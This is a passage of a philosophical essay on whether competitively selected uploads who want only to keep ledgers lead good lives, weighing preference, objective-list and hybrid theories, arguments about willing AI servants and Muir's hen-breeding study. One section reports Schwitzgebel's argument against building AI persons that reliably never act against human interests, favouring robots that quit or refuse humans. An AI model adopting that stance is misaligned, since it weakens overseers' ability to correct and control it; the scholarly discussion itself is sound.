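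Gwern replies that this matters only if the judge must never err. A reader's comment on the outline adds that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither is better. Both replies are sensible for someone choosing between careers, but they don't help with k, because a builder can make the judge consistent, confident and well-travelled at any value of k.

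Having many such judges vote would not help much either. If their votes make one life better than another, competition could change which life is better by multiplying judges with a low k. If the votes are only evidence of which life is better, something else must make it better, and the defender has not yet said what.

### One preference from two points in time

Someone whose preferences change can at least be asked about them before and after the change. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from one point in time and good for her when judged from another. The argument depends on transformative experiences, which can change what a person cares about so deeply that different things become good for her.

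Suppose a generalist could move either to a town with nothing but ledgers, which would make her want only ledgers, or to a city full of musicians, which would deepen her love of music. Before she moves, the city may well be the better choice for her. But if she moves to the town and the change is complete, accurate ledgers may then be better for her than concerts, because she could no longer get much from a concert. The two judgements are consistent because the first compares two ways she could change and the second compares what would benefit her now that she has changed. Terlazzo argues that both hold on the most widely defended theories of well-being.

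Only the later judgement carries over to successive generations. Once the specialists exist, accurate ledgers may be what is good for them, and trying to interest them in the violin would be pointless. The earlier judgement applies only to someone who could have developed differently, and a specialist descended from specialists never had that alternative. Her generalist ancestors could have had music-loving successors, but those would have been different people, so she has not lost a better life that was once open to her. Her ancestors may have wished for musical descendants, but their wish doesn't give her a second point of view from which to judge her own life.

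Uploads complicate this a little. If an employer edits one worker in small steps over a thousand years and she remains the same person, both of Terlazzo's judgements apply to her, and the editing may have been bad for her even if ledgers are what benefit her by the end. If the employer instead deletes her and runs a different worker, the two judgements do not both apply. In practice, it may be very hard to tell which has happened.

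### Preferences formed in acceptable conditions

Some wants look suspect because of the state a person was in when she formed them. Richard Arneson, in articles from around 1990, equated a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors in reasoning. A defender of the preference standard could count only wants that arose in such conditions or would arise in them again. This would exclude wants that come from panic, confusion or ignorance. If a worker wants to stay at her desk only because she is terrified of deletion, that want would not count, and she would perhaps lose most of her score.

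The specialist meets Arneson's conditions easily, because she can be calm, clear-headed and well informed. When she deliberates about what to do with her life, she cares only about how accurate the ledgers will be.

Connie Rosati has objected to this sort of deliberation. As Beaulieu summarises her objection in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a full-information theory identifies a person with her current motives, so it can't properly address what kind of person to be. People hold ideals that conflict with their motives. A coward may admire courage but remain a coward even when given more facts. Beaulieu replies that we can treat a person's ideals as part of her motives, so that the informed self takes them into account.

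This reply may be enough for the coward, who already has an ideal to appeal to, and for a specialist who admires sociable people. But if the specialist's only ideal is the perfect bookkeeper, including her ideals makes no difference, and her answer to Rosati's question about what kind of person to be will be the one that competition produced.

One could also set conditions on how people first come to have motives. These conditions can't require consent, since an infant has no earlier preferences to consult, and every upbringing encourages some tastes at the expense of others. A more workable rule is that an upbringing should leave a wide range of tastes open. The specialist who grew up among friends, musicians and libraries had such an upbringing. She also passes Colburn's test of autonomy, because she can know where her love of ledgers came from and still keep it.

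To exclude her, the rule would have to apply to her inherited nature and require that she was born able to develop many different tastes. But most people are born unable to enjoy the taste of grass or to find their way by echoes as bats do, and nobody discounts their other preferences for that reason. An inborn indifference to friendship seems different because friendship seems worth caring about.

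### When competition shapes reflection

Brandt's exposure, Railton's advice and Arneson's deliberation all depend on how a person responds to facts and experiences, and selection can change those responses as well as what people want. Suppose every worker in a population wants only accurate ledgers, but half are "waverers", who would acquire the generalists' ten desires if they heard good music. The rest would hear the same music and go back to work. In each generation, a tenth of the waverers hear music, quit and leave no successors, while every other worker leaves one exact copy, so waverers become rarer.

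The table tracks their average score, based first on the wants they have at work and then on the wants they would have after Brandt's treatment. The treatment would leave each waverer with eleven wants, one of them met.

| Generation | Share of waverers | Mean score, actual wants | Mean score, wants after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 11% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
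| 44 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.99 |

At the start, Brandt's treatment would show that half the population is missing a great deal, but after 44 generations it would show almost nothing. The work and the music are the same, and no worker has come to see anything more clearly. The result changes because workers who would have failed the test have left fewer successors.

Selection can do this only to responses that affect how many successors someone leaves. If there were no music anywhere, waverers would never walk out, and they would remain half the population. A defender of the preference standard who exposed them to music after 44 generations would then find them, and would have good grounds for calling their lives impoverished by their own lights. So the filters may work best on workers who have never met the alternatives. They will do worse in a society that offers its workers concerts and libraries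 and copies only those who stay at their desks, though visitors would probably find that society more reassuring. (Unused capacities may also decay, especially if an engineer can save resources by deleting them.)

### Making the filter stricter

A defender who still thinks the specialists' lives are poor can always add conditions that preferences must meet to count. *On the limits of idealized values*, an online essay about theories of this kind, lists vivid imaginative acquaintance, long reflection and argument, and the removal of "biases" among the possible improvements. A specialist might well fail the last condition if indifference to friendship counted as a bias, but someone would have to decide that it does.

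This is close to David Enoch's general objection to correcting people's preferences before counting them. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a reading with a flat battery would be as correct as any other. Similarly, Enoch thinks, if a person's wants determine what is good for her, there is no reason to correct them first. In his view, theorists who do so are adjusting their theory to fit beliefs they already hold about the good.

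Sobel replies that they have a better reason. Someone who wants to know which ice cream you like best will clean your palate between flavours and make sure you are equally hungry for each, so that you respond to the flavours as they are. She needs no idea of which flavour you ought to prefer, and experts can run such tests blind. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture is not really for the thing itself, so a theorist who cares about desires has a reason to correct the picture. Sobel adds that anyone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose outcome is so hard to know.

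His reply seems right about the woman and her high school sweetheart, but it also limits what the filter can do to the specialist. Giving her an accurate picture of friendship is fair preparation for choosing, like cleansing your palate. Giving her a desire for friends goes further, as if the experimenter had altered your taste buds until you preferred vanilla. With an accurate picture, the specialist still chooses her ledgers. If the defender then adds conditions until she chooses differently, Enoch's charge is fair after all.

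According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, the philosopher James Griffin held that desires are subordinate to what is good, and that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. On this view, a critic can discount the specialist's desire if accurate ledgers are not worth wanting for their own sake. But whether they are worth wanting is not a question about her preferences, however well informed, and answering it requires an account of which things are good.

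## Judging the lives by a list of goods

An objective list theorist names the goods that make a life go well, says how much of each a particular life contains, and combines the amounts to judge that life. A person's wants matter only where wanting is part of one of the goods, as it is in friendship.

### Two lists

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, names ten central capabilities, which are things a person should be able to do or be:

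- to live a life of normal length
- to have good bodily health
- to move freely and be safe from assault
- to use the senses, imagination and thought
- to love, grieve and feel other emotions
- to reflect on how to live
- to live with and show concern for others, and to have their respect
- to live in relation to animals and nature
- to play
- to have some control over one's political and material surroundings

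Nussbaum thinks respect for human dignity requires every citizen to reach an ample threshold of all ten capabilities. A government cannot make up for too little of one by supplying more of another, or by handing out money. A specialist who cannot love anyone is therefore below the threshold even if she has good health, property and a vote, and however well her work goes. Her work may fall short too, because the last capability includes being able to form relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

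Nussbaum was writing about what governments owe their citizens, and she chose not to give a full account of how good a life is. So we can't use her thresholds to measure how much worse off a specialist is than a generalist.

*A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) offers a list that suits this comparison better: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Fletcher gives these goods no weights, so the scores below, out of ten, are only illustrative. They assume a specialist who loves her work.

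| Good | Generalist | Specialist | Reason for the specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 6 | 7 | She succeeds every day at exacting work |
| Friendship | 7 | 0 | She cares about nobody |
| Happiness | 6 | 8 | She is content and has no regrets |
| Pleasure | 6 | 5 | She enjoys her work, but not food, music or jokes |
| Self-respect | 6 | 6 | She is proud of her standards |
| Virtue | 6 | 2 | She is honest and patient, but indifferent to other people |
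| Total | 37 | 28 | |

The specialist has no friends, but she would still come out ahead if we gave achievement and happiness more than four times the weight of the other goods. Fletcher also leaves open whether a good life needs some particular goods or just enough of any one. She may have a good life if achievement alone is enough, but not if friendship is necessary.

Her score for achievement is the most debatable. Hooker, a philosopher who lists "significant achievement" among the goods, thinks a person gains nothing from fulfilling a pointless desire, such as wanting to turn on as many radios as possible. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, accepts stamp collecting as an achievement but rejects counting blades of grass, because a goal must have a recognisable place in human life. Keeping ledgers usually passes this test, since a firm needs to know what it owes. But if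 everyone were a specialist and the ledgers recorded only the production of paper, ink and desks for keeping ledgers, the work would be much closer to counting grass. If her achievement score fell from 7 to 1, her total would fall to 22, although her working day would be the same.

### The same verdict for any history

Suppose three bookkeepers have identical lives. One adapted to a town that offered nothing but bookkeeping, one descends from specialists, and one gave up everything else after years of careful thought. A critic who objects to how preferences arise can fault only the first, but all three lives score the same on Fletcher's list because they contain the same goods.

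The list also explains why some adaptations do not worry us. Suppose a paralysed dancer loses interest in dancing and turns to painting, teaching and her friends. She has adapted as thoroughly as the first bookkeeper, but her life still contains friendship, achievement and pleasure.

Some lists give a little weight to how a person's wants were formed. The list in Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) includes autonomy, loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, achievement and pleasure. If autonomy requires people to form their wants independently, the bookkeeper who adapted may have less of it than the born specialist, though both lack loving relationships.

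### Goods that leave her cold

A standard objection to lists starts from Railton's principle that a person's good must be able to engage her (he also states it in an essay in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, 2003). Friendship does not engage the specialist at all, so on this principle it isn't part of her good, and a critic can't count its absence against her life.

Fletcher replies that every good on his list includes some favourable attitude. A friend feels affection, and someone who achieves a goal was aiming at it, so nobody can have these goods and be completely indifferent to them. He agrees that some other lists would be alienating, such as one on which people did well merely by filling a certain social role, even if they hated it.

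This reply shows that friendship would engage the specialist if she had it, but she neither has it nor wants it. Reichlin similarly objects that someone can drift into a friendship he never wanted, and that his concern for his friend does not show that friendship satisfies his deepest desires. Reichlin instead predicts that most people who do not want a good on the list will come to want it once they have experienced it. That is often true of shy people, but it is false of a specialist who grew up among friends and musicians and still wanted only ledgers.

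A critic could instead grant that Railton's principle is persuasive as advice about helping someone, but argue that even if no friend could benefit the specialist as she is, a life in which she loved her friends as well as her ledgers might contain more good than her actual life. On this view, her life is poor because few good things can engage her. A defender of the specialists will answer that an agent who loved her friends would be a different kind of agent, and that we should not measure the specialist against that agent.

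Hedonists face the problem of alienation too. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. A hedonist has to say that pleasure would still be good for him. Fletcher also answers the charge that lists are elitist or disrespectful by pointing out that claiming something is good for someone does not justify forcing it on her.

### Who decides what goes on the list?

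To test whether a list is missing something, Fletcher suggests imagining two people with the same amounts of every good on it, then giving one of them the candidate good as well. If she now seems better off, that is some evidence that the candidate belongs on the list. To test an item already on the list, we imagine two lives that differ only in that item. If they seem equally good, the item may not belong. He allows that a result can mislead, since knowledge, for example, might pass only because gaining it is often an achievement.

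A specialist who followed this method correctly would end up with a different list. She would see a more accurate ledger as a clear gain, but a bookkeeper with a close friend would seem to her no better off for it, so she would remove friendship from the list and add accuracy.

Fletcher says that explanation ends at some point in every theory of well-being. A hedonist cannot say much about why pleasure is good, nor can a desire theorist about why getting what one wants is good. This is a fair reply to someone who calls lists arbitrary, but it doesn't help us choose between Fletcher's list and the specialist's.

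Reichlin tries to give the items a common justification. He thinks a good belongs on the list if it is desirable, which requires it to meet five conditions:

- Most people desire it most of the time.
- Most people who have it enjoy it, even if they did not want it beforehand.
- The satisfaction lasts.
- People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

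Reichlin uses these five conditions to defend six goods: friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. But once there are 10,240 specialists and only ninety generalists, friendship fails the first condition, while accurate ledgers probably meet all five. Reichlin says that desires only reveal what is good and do not make it good, yet he also says that the five conditions are necessary and sufficient for desirability. If "people" includes specialists, friendship stopped being desirable when they became the majority. He could answer that "people" means human beings, since he grounds desirability in basic features of human nature, but then it is unclear why his list should apply to specialists.

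Nussbaum thinks that the quality of an argument matters, not the number of its supporters, and she refuses to derive values from human nature. Children may be born with a capacity for cruelty, but nobody thinks that we mutilate them by leaving it undeveloped. Her argument for including play begins with women who do a paid job and then all the housework, which leaves them little chance of friendship, political life or good health. This argument doesn't apply to the specialist, whose work does not keep her from anything she wants. Nussbaum also claims that play is part of what makes a human life worthwhile, but a specialist has no reason to accept that.

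Mill's test gives the human critic one advantage, because some people love both accurate ledgers and their friends, and few of them conclude that friendship is worthless. This is some reason to trust their list over the specialist's, though a defender can reply that these people inherited their taste for company.

### The good of a kind

Perfectionists justify each item on a list of goods by saying that it develops a creature's nature. On this view, if gaining knowledge is part of human nature, then knowledge is part of human well-being. Aristotle argued that the good of any being depends on its characteristic activity, which for humans is reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he seems to confuse being a good example of one's kind with having what is good for oneself. Even if a good example of humanity is virtuous, someone could still hold that pleasure or power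 would be better for that person.

Specialists characteristically keep ledgers, so a perfectionist's list of goods for them might include accuracy, concentration, and a thorough knowledge of accounting. Nearly all of them would fully meet it. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, describes and criticises a view of this sort, on which it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, because a clover does well by realising its own nature. Nicholas Agar's "species relativism" has a similar result. As Blackford (2021) explains it in *Destiny and Desire*, experiences and ways of life that one species properly values may have no value for another. Friendship would then be a human good that specialists do not need, and the critic who appealed to a list would end up approving of their lives.

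Blackford is sceptical of species relativism. He cites Allen Buchanan, who argues that we can judge human nature to be partly good and partly bad, so our standard of goodness must be somewhat independent of our nature. If we can fault human aggression, we can perhaps also fault a specialist's indifference to everyone around her.

It is also unclear whether specialists are a separate kind. Agar uses the biologists' definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. That definition doesn't settle the matter for uploads, which multiply by copying.

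In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan argues that species norms are a poor standard even when we know a creature's species. He separates a being's well-being from its "fortune", meaning how well it is faring by an appropriate standard. A contented dog has lower well-being than most people, but it is not unfortunate. A natural explanation is that the dog does well compared with what its species' typical capacities allow.

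McMahan tests this explanation by imagining a chimpanzee that genetic engineers have given the mind of a ten-year-old child. Years later, this "Superchimp" suffers brain damage that reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. McMahan thinks it is clearly more unfortunate than they are because it has lost so much, even though by the standard of its species it is not.

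McMahan then supposes that the enhancement is heritable, and that enhanced chimpanzees multiply until they outnumber the rest. The species norm would rise, so ordinary chimpanzees would become unfortunate even though nothing in their lives had changed. He calls this conclusion absurd.

Selection for specialists reverses this case. While specialists are a tenth of the population, a critic could call them unfortunate because they lack capacities that are normal for their species. Once they make up 99 percent, their own capacities are the normal ones, and a friendless specialist counts as doing well. If McMahan is right, neither side can rely on a standard based on what is normal for the species, because a change in the proportions can't make the same life go from unfortunate to fortunate.

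McMahan prefers to compare a being's well-being with what its own highest capacities make possible, including capacities it had the inborn potential to develop. A generalist who has lost her ability to care about friends is unfortunate by this measure, but a specialist who never had that ability is not. The difference between adaptation and selection matters again, this time because the agents differ in what they could once have enjoyed.

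McMahan admits that he cannot answer every objection to this account. One concerns two babies who will never develop beyond infancy. The first had the potential to do so until it suffered brain damage, while the second never had that potential. His account implies that only the first is unfortunate, which may seem arbitrary. He replies that if doctors could treat only one of them, repairing the first baby's brain would seem more important than enlarging the second's.

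He has no solution to another difficulty, which is how to decide what counts as inborn potential. If engineers could add the generalists' ten desires to a specialist overnight, perhaps she already has the potential for friendship, which would make every specialist unfortunate. But by the same reasoning, every dog would become unfortunate once someone invented a way to give dogs human intelligence.

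Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan already accepts some comparisons with others, so he should also accept comparisons with one's species. This argument would help the critic only if the relevant comparison were with humanity rather than with other specialists.

A specialist can have a low level of well-being without being unfortunate. As McMahan says, we do not think ourselves unfortunate for not being gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers favour a single account of well-being for all beings whose lives can go well or badly. Reichlin's list would suit such an account, since he thinks some non-human animals also have high levels of friendship. A critic can then rank a specialist's life below a generalist's without pitying the specialist.

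### Goods that she also wants

On hybrid theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Parfit, Joseph Raz and others, something benefits a person only if it is on the list of goods and she also wants or enjoys it. Friendship would not benefit someone who neither wanted nor enjoyed it, and the man who loves counting grass would not benefit from doing so, because counting grass is not on the list.

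If we consider only what people want, we can write a hybrid score as

W = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

Here v₁ is the value of the first good in someone's life, and a₁ is 1 if she wants it and 0 if she does not. Suppose each thing the generalist wants has a value of 1, and so do accurate ledgers. The last column of the table describes a specialist who also has good health and a wide knowledge of history, but wants neither.

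| Measure | Generalist | Specialist | Specialist with two unwanted goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of desires met | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| List of goods | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid, if accurate ledgers have no value | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The hybrid theorist agrees with Railton that the unwanted goods do not benefit the specialist, but she still ranks the specialist's life well below the generalist's. This result depends on treating desire as all-or-nothing. If we multiplied each good's value by the strength of the desire for it, a specialist whose love of ledgers had strength 10 would score 10, and fanaticism would again raise a life's score. The generalist's lead also shrinks if we subtract a penalty b for each good she wants but does not get. Her score is then 6 − 4b, which falls below the specialist's when b is more than 1.25.

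The specialist is not badly off on any of these versions. Her score is low because her life contains few goods, but she is not in pain and has no unmet desires. To call her life bad, a critic would need to identify something bad in it. Fletcher says his own list covers only the positive side of well-being, so perhaps a full theory would include evils that she suffers. Loneliness is an obvious candidate, but she does not feel lonely. A critic could say that friendlessness is bad in itself, even for someone who never minds it, but that claim would face Railton's objection again.

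### Less good than it could have been

The hybrid verdict is enough if the critic wants to show only that a life with a perfect satisfaction score can be poor. It may also be enough to support the complaint in Bostrom's 2004 paper that the workers' world would be "radically impoverished", since a world can be impoverished without being worse than nothing. But the critic cannot add that a specialist missed a better life, because a generalist's life was never open to her.

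Replacing the preference standard with a hybrid theory makes each specialist's life look poor, but she needs more than that to show that the specialists' future would be bad. A thousand generalists would have a total hybrid score of 6,000, against 1,000 for a thousand specialists, so the generalists' future would be better. But someone who adds up well-being will still prefer the specialists to an empty world. A larger population can also outweigh quality of life, as it did with satisfaction scores. After ten generations of selection, the specialists' hybrid total of 10,240 far exceeds the generalists' 540, so the specialists' multiplication still doesn't look bad to someone who cares about totals.

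### Is the comparison possible at all?

Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, concludes that it is close to impossible to assess whether a posthuman future would be ethically desirable. Bostrom is less pessimistic. He assumes that in some pairs of possible lives one is definitely better, and leaves open whether we can compare every pair.

If two specialists keep equally accurate ledgers but one also has a constant toothache that she wants to be rid of, her life is worse on every theory considered here, because it contains pain and an unmet desire and brings no extra good. An ordinary specialist and one who also wants friends and has them both have all their desires met, so the version of the preference standard that measures the share of desires met ranks their lives equally. The life with friends is better by the total of fulfilled desires, on Fletcher's list and on the hybrid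 theory. None of these measures favours the specialist without friends, so anyone who is unsure which is right has a reason to prefer the future with friends. Holm's conclusion is too strong for choices like these.

It is more plausible for the choice between specialists and generalists. The specialists do better on the share of desires met, the generalists do better on the hybrid theory, and which group does better on Fletcher's list depends on how its goods are weighted.

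Bostrom and Blackford both stress how little of a posthuman future we can imagine. This limit is a serious problem if our descendants have thoughts and feelings we can't have, but a specialist's life is much simpler than ours. Two people could agree on every detail of her working day and still disagree about whether a generalist's life is better.

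## Servants designed to be willing and animals bred for cages

Our reaction to the specialists may depend partly on who we imagine gaining from their contentment. We can check this against two other debates in which someone makes a contented creature for their own purposes. One is about artificial persons designed to enjoy serving people, and the other is about farm animals bred or engineered to fit crowded housing. An objection that depends on what the maker did will not apply to specialists who became common simply by leaving more successors.

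### A robot that loves laundry

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, imagines a household robot that wants to do laundry because it finds the look and smell of clean clothes as rewarding as people find an orgasm. He assumes that the robot is a person, as intelligent as we are and just as worthy of respect. He accepts that slavery is wrong, but argues that this robot differs from a slave because it works willingly. He concludes that people may build such robots and let them do the laundry.

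His defence does not cover changing the desires of somebody who already exists, and he thinks it plainly wrong to turn an independent person into an eager servant. The robot has to love laundry from the start, which makes it more like a specialist than a generalist who lost her other desires.

Petersen compares the robot to a retriever. Breeders gave retrievers a love of fetching because it was useful to hunters, yet nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing a stick for it. A far more intelligent retriever with the same love of fetching would just be more resourceful at it. People would find such a life dull because they lack the taste for fetching, but a robot might be just as puzzled by their taste for tea.

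The usual objection is that the same reasoning would permit engineering human beings for menial work, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen shares the feeling that this would be wrong, but he argues that no explanation of why it is wrong also condemns the robot:

- A Kantian cares about autonomy. If the robot is capable of autonomy, we respect it by letting it pursue its own goal, which is clean laundry. If it is not, we cannot wrong it by letting it wash any more than we can wrong a washing machine.
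- An Aristotelian may say that engineering people for laundry takes them away from the natural human function. But a robot has no function except the one its designers give it.
- A follower of Mill may say that the robot has only lower pleasures. Petersen takes this most seriously, but he replies that whoever builds the robot is adding a contented life to the world, not putting a fool in the place of a Socrates. If adding such a life made the world worse, so would the birth of every dolphin, whose pleasures are simpler still.

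The reply to Mill works only if the servants exist in addition to other people, not in place of them. Petersen accepts that when we must create one of two possible people, it is at least permissible to prefer the one who will have the better life. In the earlier example of selection, the ninety generalists are still there when the specialists number 10,240, so the specialists are additional. But specialists do replace generalists if the choice is between a thousand of one and a thousand of the other, or if, as Bostrom feared, specialists use up resources that could have supported generalists. In these cases, Petersen's own reasoning leads back to the question of whose life is better.

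He also attaches conditions to his defence. If people no longer needed their laundry done, it would be wrong simply to deny the robot its work. The robot would be free to leave if it reasoned its way out of its love of washing. He advises people to allow a wide margin for error, because they would have so much to gain from believing that this is permissible.

### The designer's vice

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski concedes that such servants might do more good than harm, and that on some accounts they could be fully autonomous. He still thinks designing them is wrong because it shows the vice of manipulativeness. He takes his account of this vice from Marcia Baron, whose broadly Aristotelian view is that a manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others do what he wants. A designer who gives a servant an overwhelming desire to serve leaves it with one realistic career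 and treats its whole plan of life as his to decide.

The fault in designing a willing servant is entirely the designer's. The servant might have an excellent life, and it need not have been manipulated, since it never had another plan for anyone to interfere with.

Manipulativeness comes in degrees, so it is hard to say how much choice a designer must leave. Chomanski thinks that building a servant with an 80 percent chance of choosing service would still be manipulative, though he admits that any exact threshold may be arbitrary. The charge also applies to someone who builds an artificial person with an overwhelming love of poetry, since that would fix its plan of life just as firmly. If manipulativeness were all that was wrong with making a willing bookkeeper, making a willing poet would be equally wrong, but most critics of the specialists want to say that the poet has a better life.

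### Desires that depend on someone else's

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers AI servants that are about as sophisticated as people, enjoy their work, and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence and want nothing else. He argues that creating them would impair their autonomy, meaning, broadly, their ability to govern themselves. He gives several reasons, which differ about what is at fault.

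One objection concerns what the servant wants. It wants to vacuum because somebody else wants a clean room, and to drive because somebody else wants to get somewhere. Bales compares it to a wife, imagined by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Bales thinks both lack self-respect, because their reasons for acting always come from another person's wishes, while that person's reasons do not come from theirs. The objection is to this relationship and to how the servant sees its place in it, so it would not apply to a robot that loved laundry for its own sake.

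Another reason is that makers show disrespect when they direct someone's whole agency toward their own convenience. Bales says that only an agent can show disrespect, which explains why the laws of physics do not threaten anyone's autonomy, although they helped shape everyone's desires. He doubts that he would lack autonomy if a god had designed him. In his view, a creator can choose someone's goals without impairing her autonomy if the creator has her flourishing in mind and leaves her substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it.

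A further reason draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student, and Beth is a more relaxed one. Their dean hypnotises Beth until her mind closely resembles Ann's. Ann seems autonomous and Beth does not, although they now want the same things. Mele attributes the difference to compulsion, and Bales reads him as holding that a creature can be compelled from the start if it comes into existence with desires it is practically unable to shed. Human beings probably have a few such desires, for food and warmth, but many others that they can revise. A servant that wants only to serve has no desires that it can revise, and this fault lies in the servant's own mind.

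Bales does not think his arguments condemn breeding retrievers, because Labradors have many desires that don't depend on ours. For example, they often want to keep fetching after their owners want to stop. He also rejects the reply that a servant has no complaint because it would otherwise not exist. We may wrong someone without making them worse off, as when a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is out of the room. Bales adds a principle from Smolkin, that we wrong someone if we create them with a life that lacks a central good needed for flourishing, and he counts autonomy as one of these goods.

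### Klara

*Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) takes its main example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an intelligent, perceptive "Artificial Friend" designed to care for one child. She would gladly die to make the child's life modestly better. At the end of the novel she stands in a junkyard, serenely remembering her years of service. Nobody is unhappy because she exists, and several people are happier. Schwitzgebel nevertheless calls her creation an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence to see herself as other people's equal but not the emotional capacity to value herself as one.

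He argues that recognising one's own moral worth is good in itself. In one argument, he imagines Klara changed only so that she appreciates her own worth. He thinks the world is better after this change, even ignoring its consequences, but he admits that the argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share this intuition.

His other main argument starts from the worth of other people. Failing to recognise it would be a serious moral flaw, and it would be odd if everybody deserved respect except oneself. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and respect them all, then notice that one of them is you. It would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone doesn't matter. Schwitzgebel expects classical utilitarians to remain unconvinced, since a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure and very little suffering.

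Schwitzgebel does not object to humble work or simple tastes. He describes Cam, who has cleaned up in the student cafeteria at his university since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam never sought promotion. He enjoys short intellectual conversations with professors, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Cam respects himself, and Schwitzgebel would have no objection to a robot that chose a similar life on similar grounds. But such a robot would quit if conditions became bad, and would not hand over its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. Schwitzgebel therefore opposes building artificial persons who can be relied on never to act against human interests.

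Schwitzgebel blames Klara's makers, but he also sees Klara's failure to recognise her own worth as a flaw in her. He says such a failure is a flaw whether it is inborn or learned, so a person can have it even if nobody instilled it in her.

### The same minds without a maker

The table shows what happens to these objections if selection, instead of a designer, produced the willing worker.

| Objection | Where the fault lies | Without a designer | Does it apply to a specialist? |
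|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulativeness (Chomanski) | The designer's character | It lapses | No |
| Disrespect for agency (Bales) | The designer's attitude | It lapses | No |
| Derivative desires (Bales) | The relationship and the servant's outlook | It remains | Only if she wants accurate ledgers because someone else does |
| Desires she cannot shed (Mele, as Bales reads him) | The servant's mind | It remains | Yes, if ledgers are all she wants |
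| Lack of self-respect (Schwitzgebel) | The servant's outlook | The flaw remains, but there may be nobody to blame | Perhaps |

A specialist probably cannot give up her love of ledgers, since she has no other desire that would give her a reason to try. But an agent who cared only about music, and could not stop, would have the same defect, so the objection is to having a single fixed desire, whatever its object. As with Colburn's account, a critic must also show that a lack of autonomy makes the specialist's life go worse. Bales supplies this premise when he calls autonomy a central good of a life well lived. Since the specialist does not want autonomy, the premise places it on an objective list of goods.

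Self-respect is harder to assess. The specialist is proud of her standards, and she would resist anyone who tried to make her falsify a figure. But Schwitzgebel means more by self-respect than pride in one's work. A person who recognises her own worth minds how others treat her, whereas the specialist would not mind working in a freezing cellar if the cold never affected her bookkeeping. Competition may well favour such indifference. If workers who insist on heating cost more, employers will make fewer copies of them.

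Even so, a critic who thinks the specialist's life is thin cannot base the objection on self-respect. Suppose we give the specialist a firm sense of her own worth and change nothing else. She now demands heating and a decent chair, and she leaves when her employer refuses. She still has no friends and no interest in music, so her life lacks most of what the critic found missing.

Schwitzgebel argues that the universe is better for containing creatures who recognise their own worth. Someone could agree with this and still think that Klara's life goes perfectly well for her. His argument would then count against the step from good lives to a good future, but not against the desire theory of well-being.

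Even when nobody designs the workers' desires, someone may still choose which desires become common, as an employer does when he copies one worker rather than another. If he copies workers because they will never ask for anything, his attitude is close to the one Chomanski condemns. It is much harder to accuse him of arranging their lives if he copies whoever keeps the best ledgers and those workers happen to be docile. Animal breeders are in a similar position, and they have records of what their choices produced.

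### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers commonly trim hens' beaks to limit the damage, but trimming causes pain. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an attempt to breed hens that could live together without trimming. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed hens that had the same father together in a cage, and kept or rejected each such family as a group. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line in single cages.

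In the second generation, 68 percent of the hens in shared cages died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8 percent did, about the same as the 9.1 percent among unselected hens living alone. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

The decision to judge whole families was important, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a gentle hen lays 240 eggs a year. Another hen has a gene that makes her lay ten more, but it also makes her peck, which costs each of her cagemates five eggs. If there are k peckers in a shared cage,

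- each gentle hen lays 240 − 5k eggs
- each pecker lays 250 − 5(k − 1), or 255 − 5k

A pecker always lays 15 more eggs than a gentle hen in the same cage, and 10 more when each lives alone. A breeder who selects the best individual layers will therefore end up with peckers, even though a cage of twelve peckers produces only 195 eggs per hen and a cage of twelve gentle hens produces 240. Selecting the best cages instead will produce gentle hens.

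*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (2014), a review by researchers at Purdue University and the US Department of Agriculture, describes a later trial that fits this pattern. The trial compared three lines of hens with untrimmed beaks in twelve-bird cages. By 58 weeks of age, 20 percent of the hens from Muir's selected line had died, compared with 54 percent of the unselected controls and 89 percent of a commercial line. The commercial line came from the same stock, but breeders had spent another twenty years selecting it for the output of individual hens in single-bird cages. It still laid the most eggs when the hens were housed that way.

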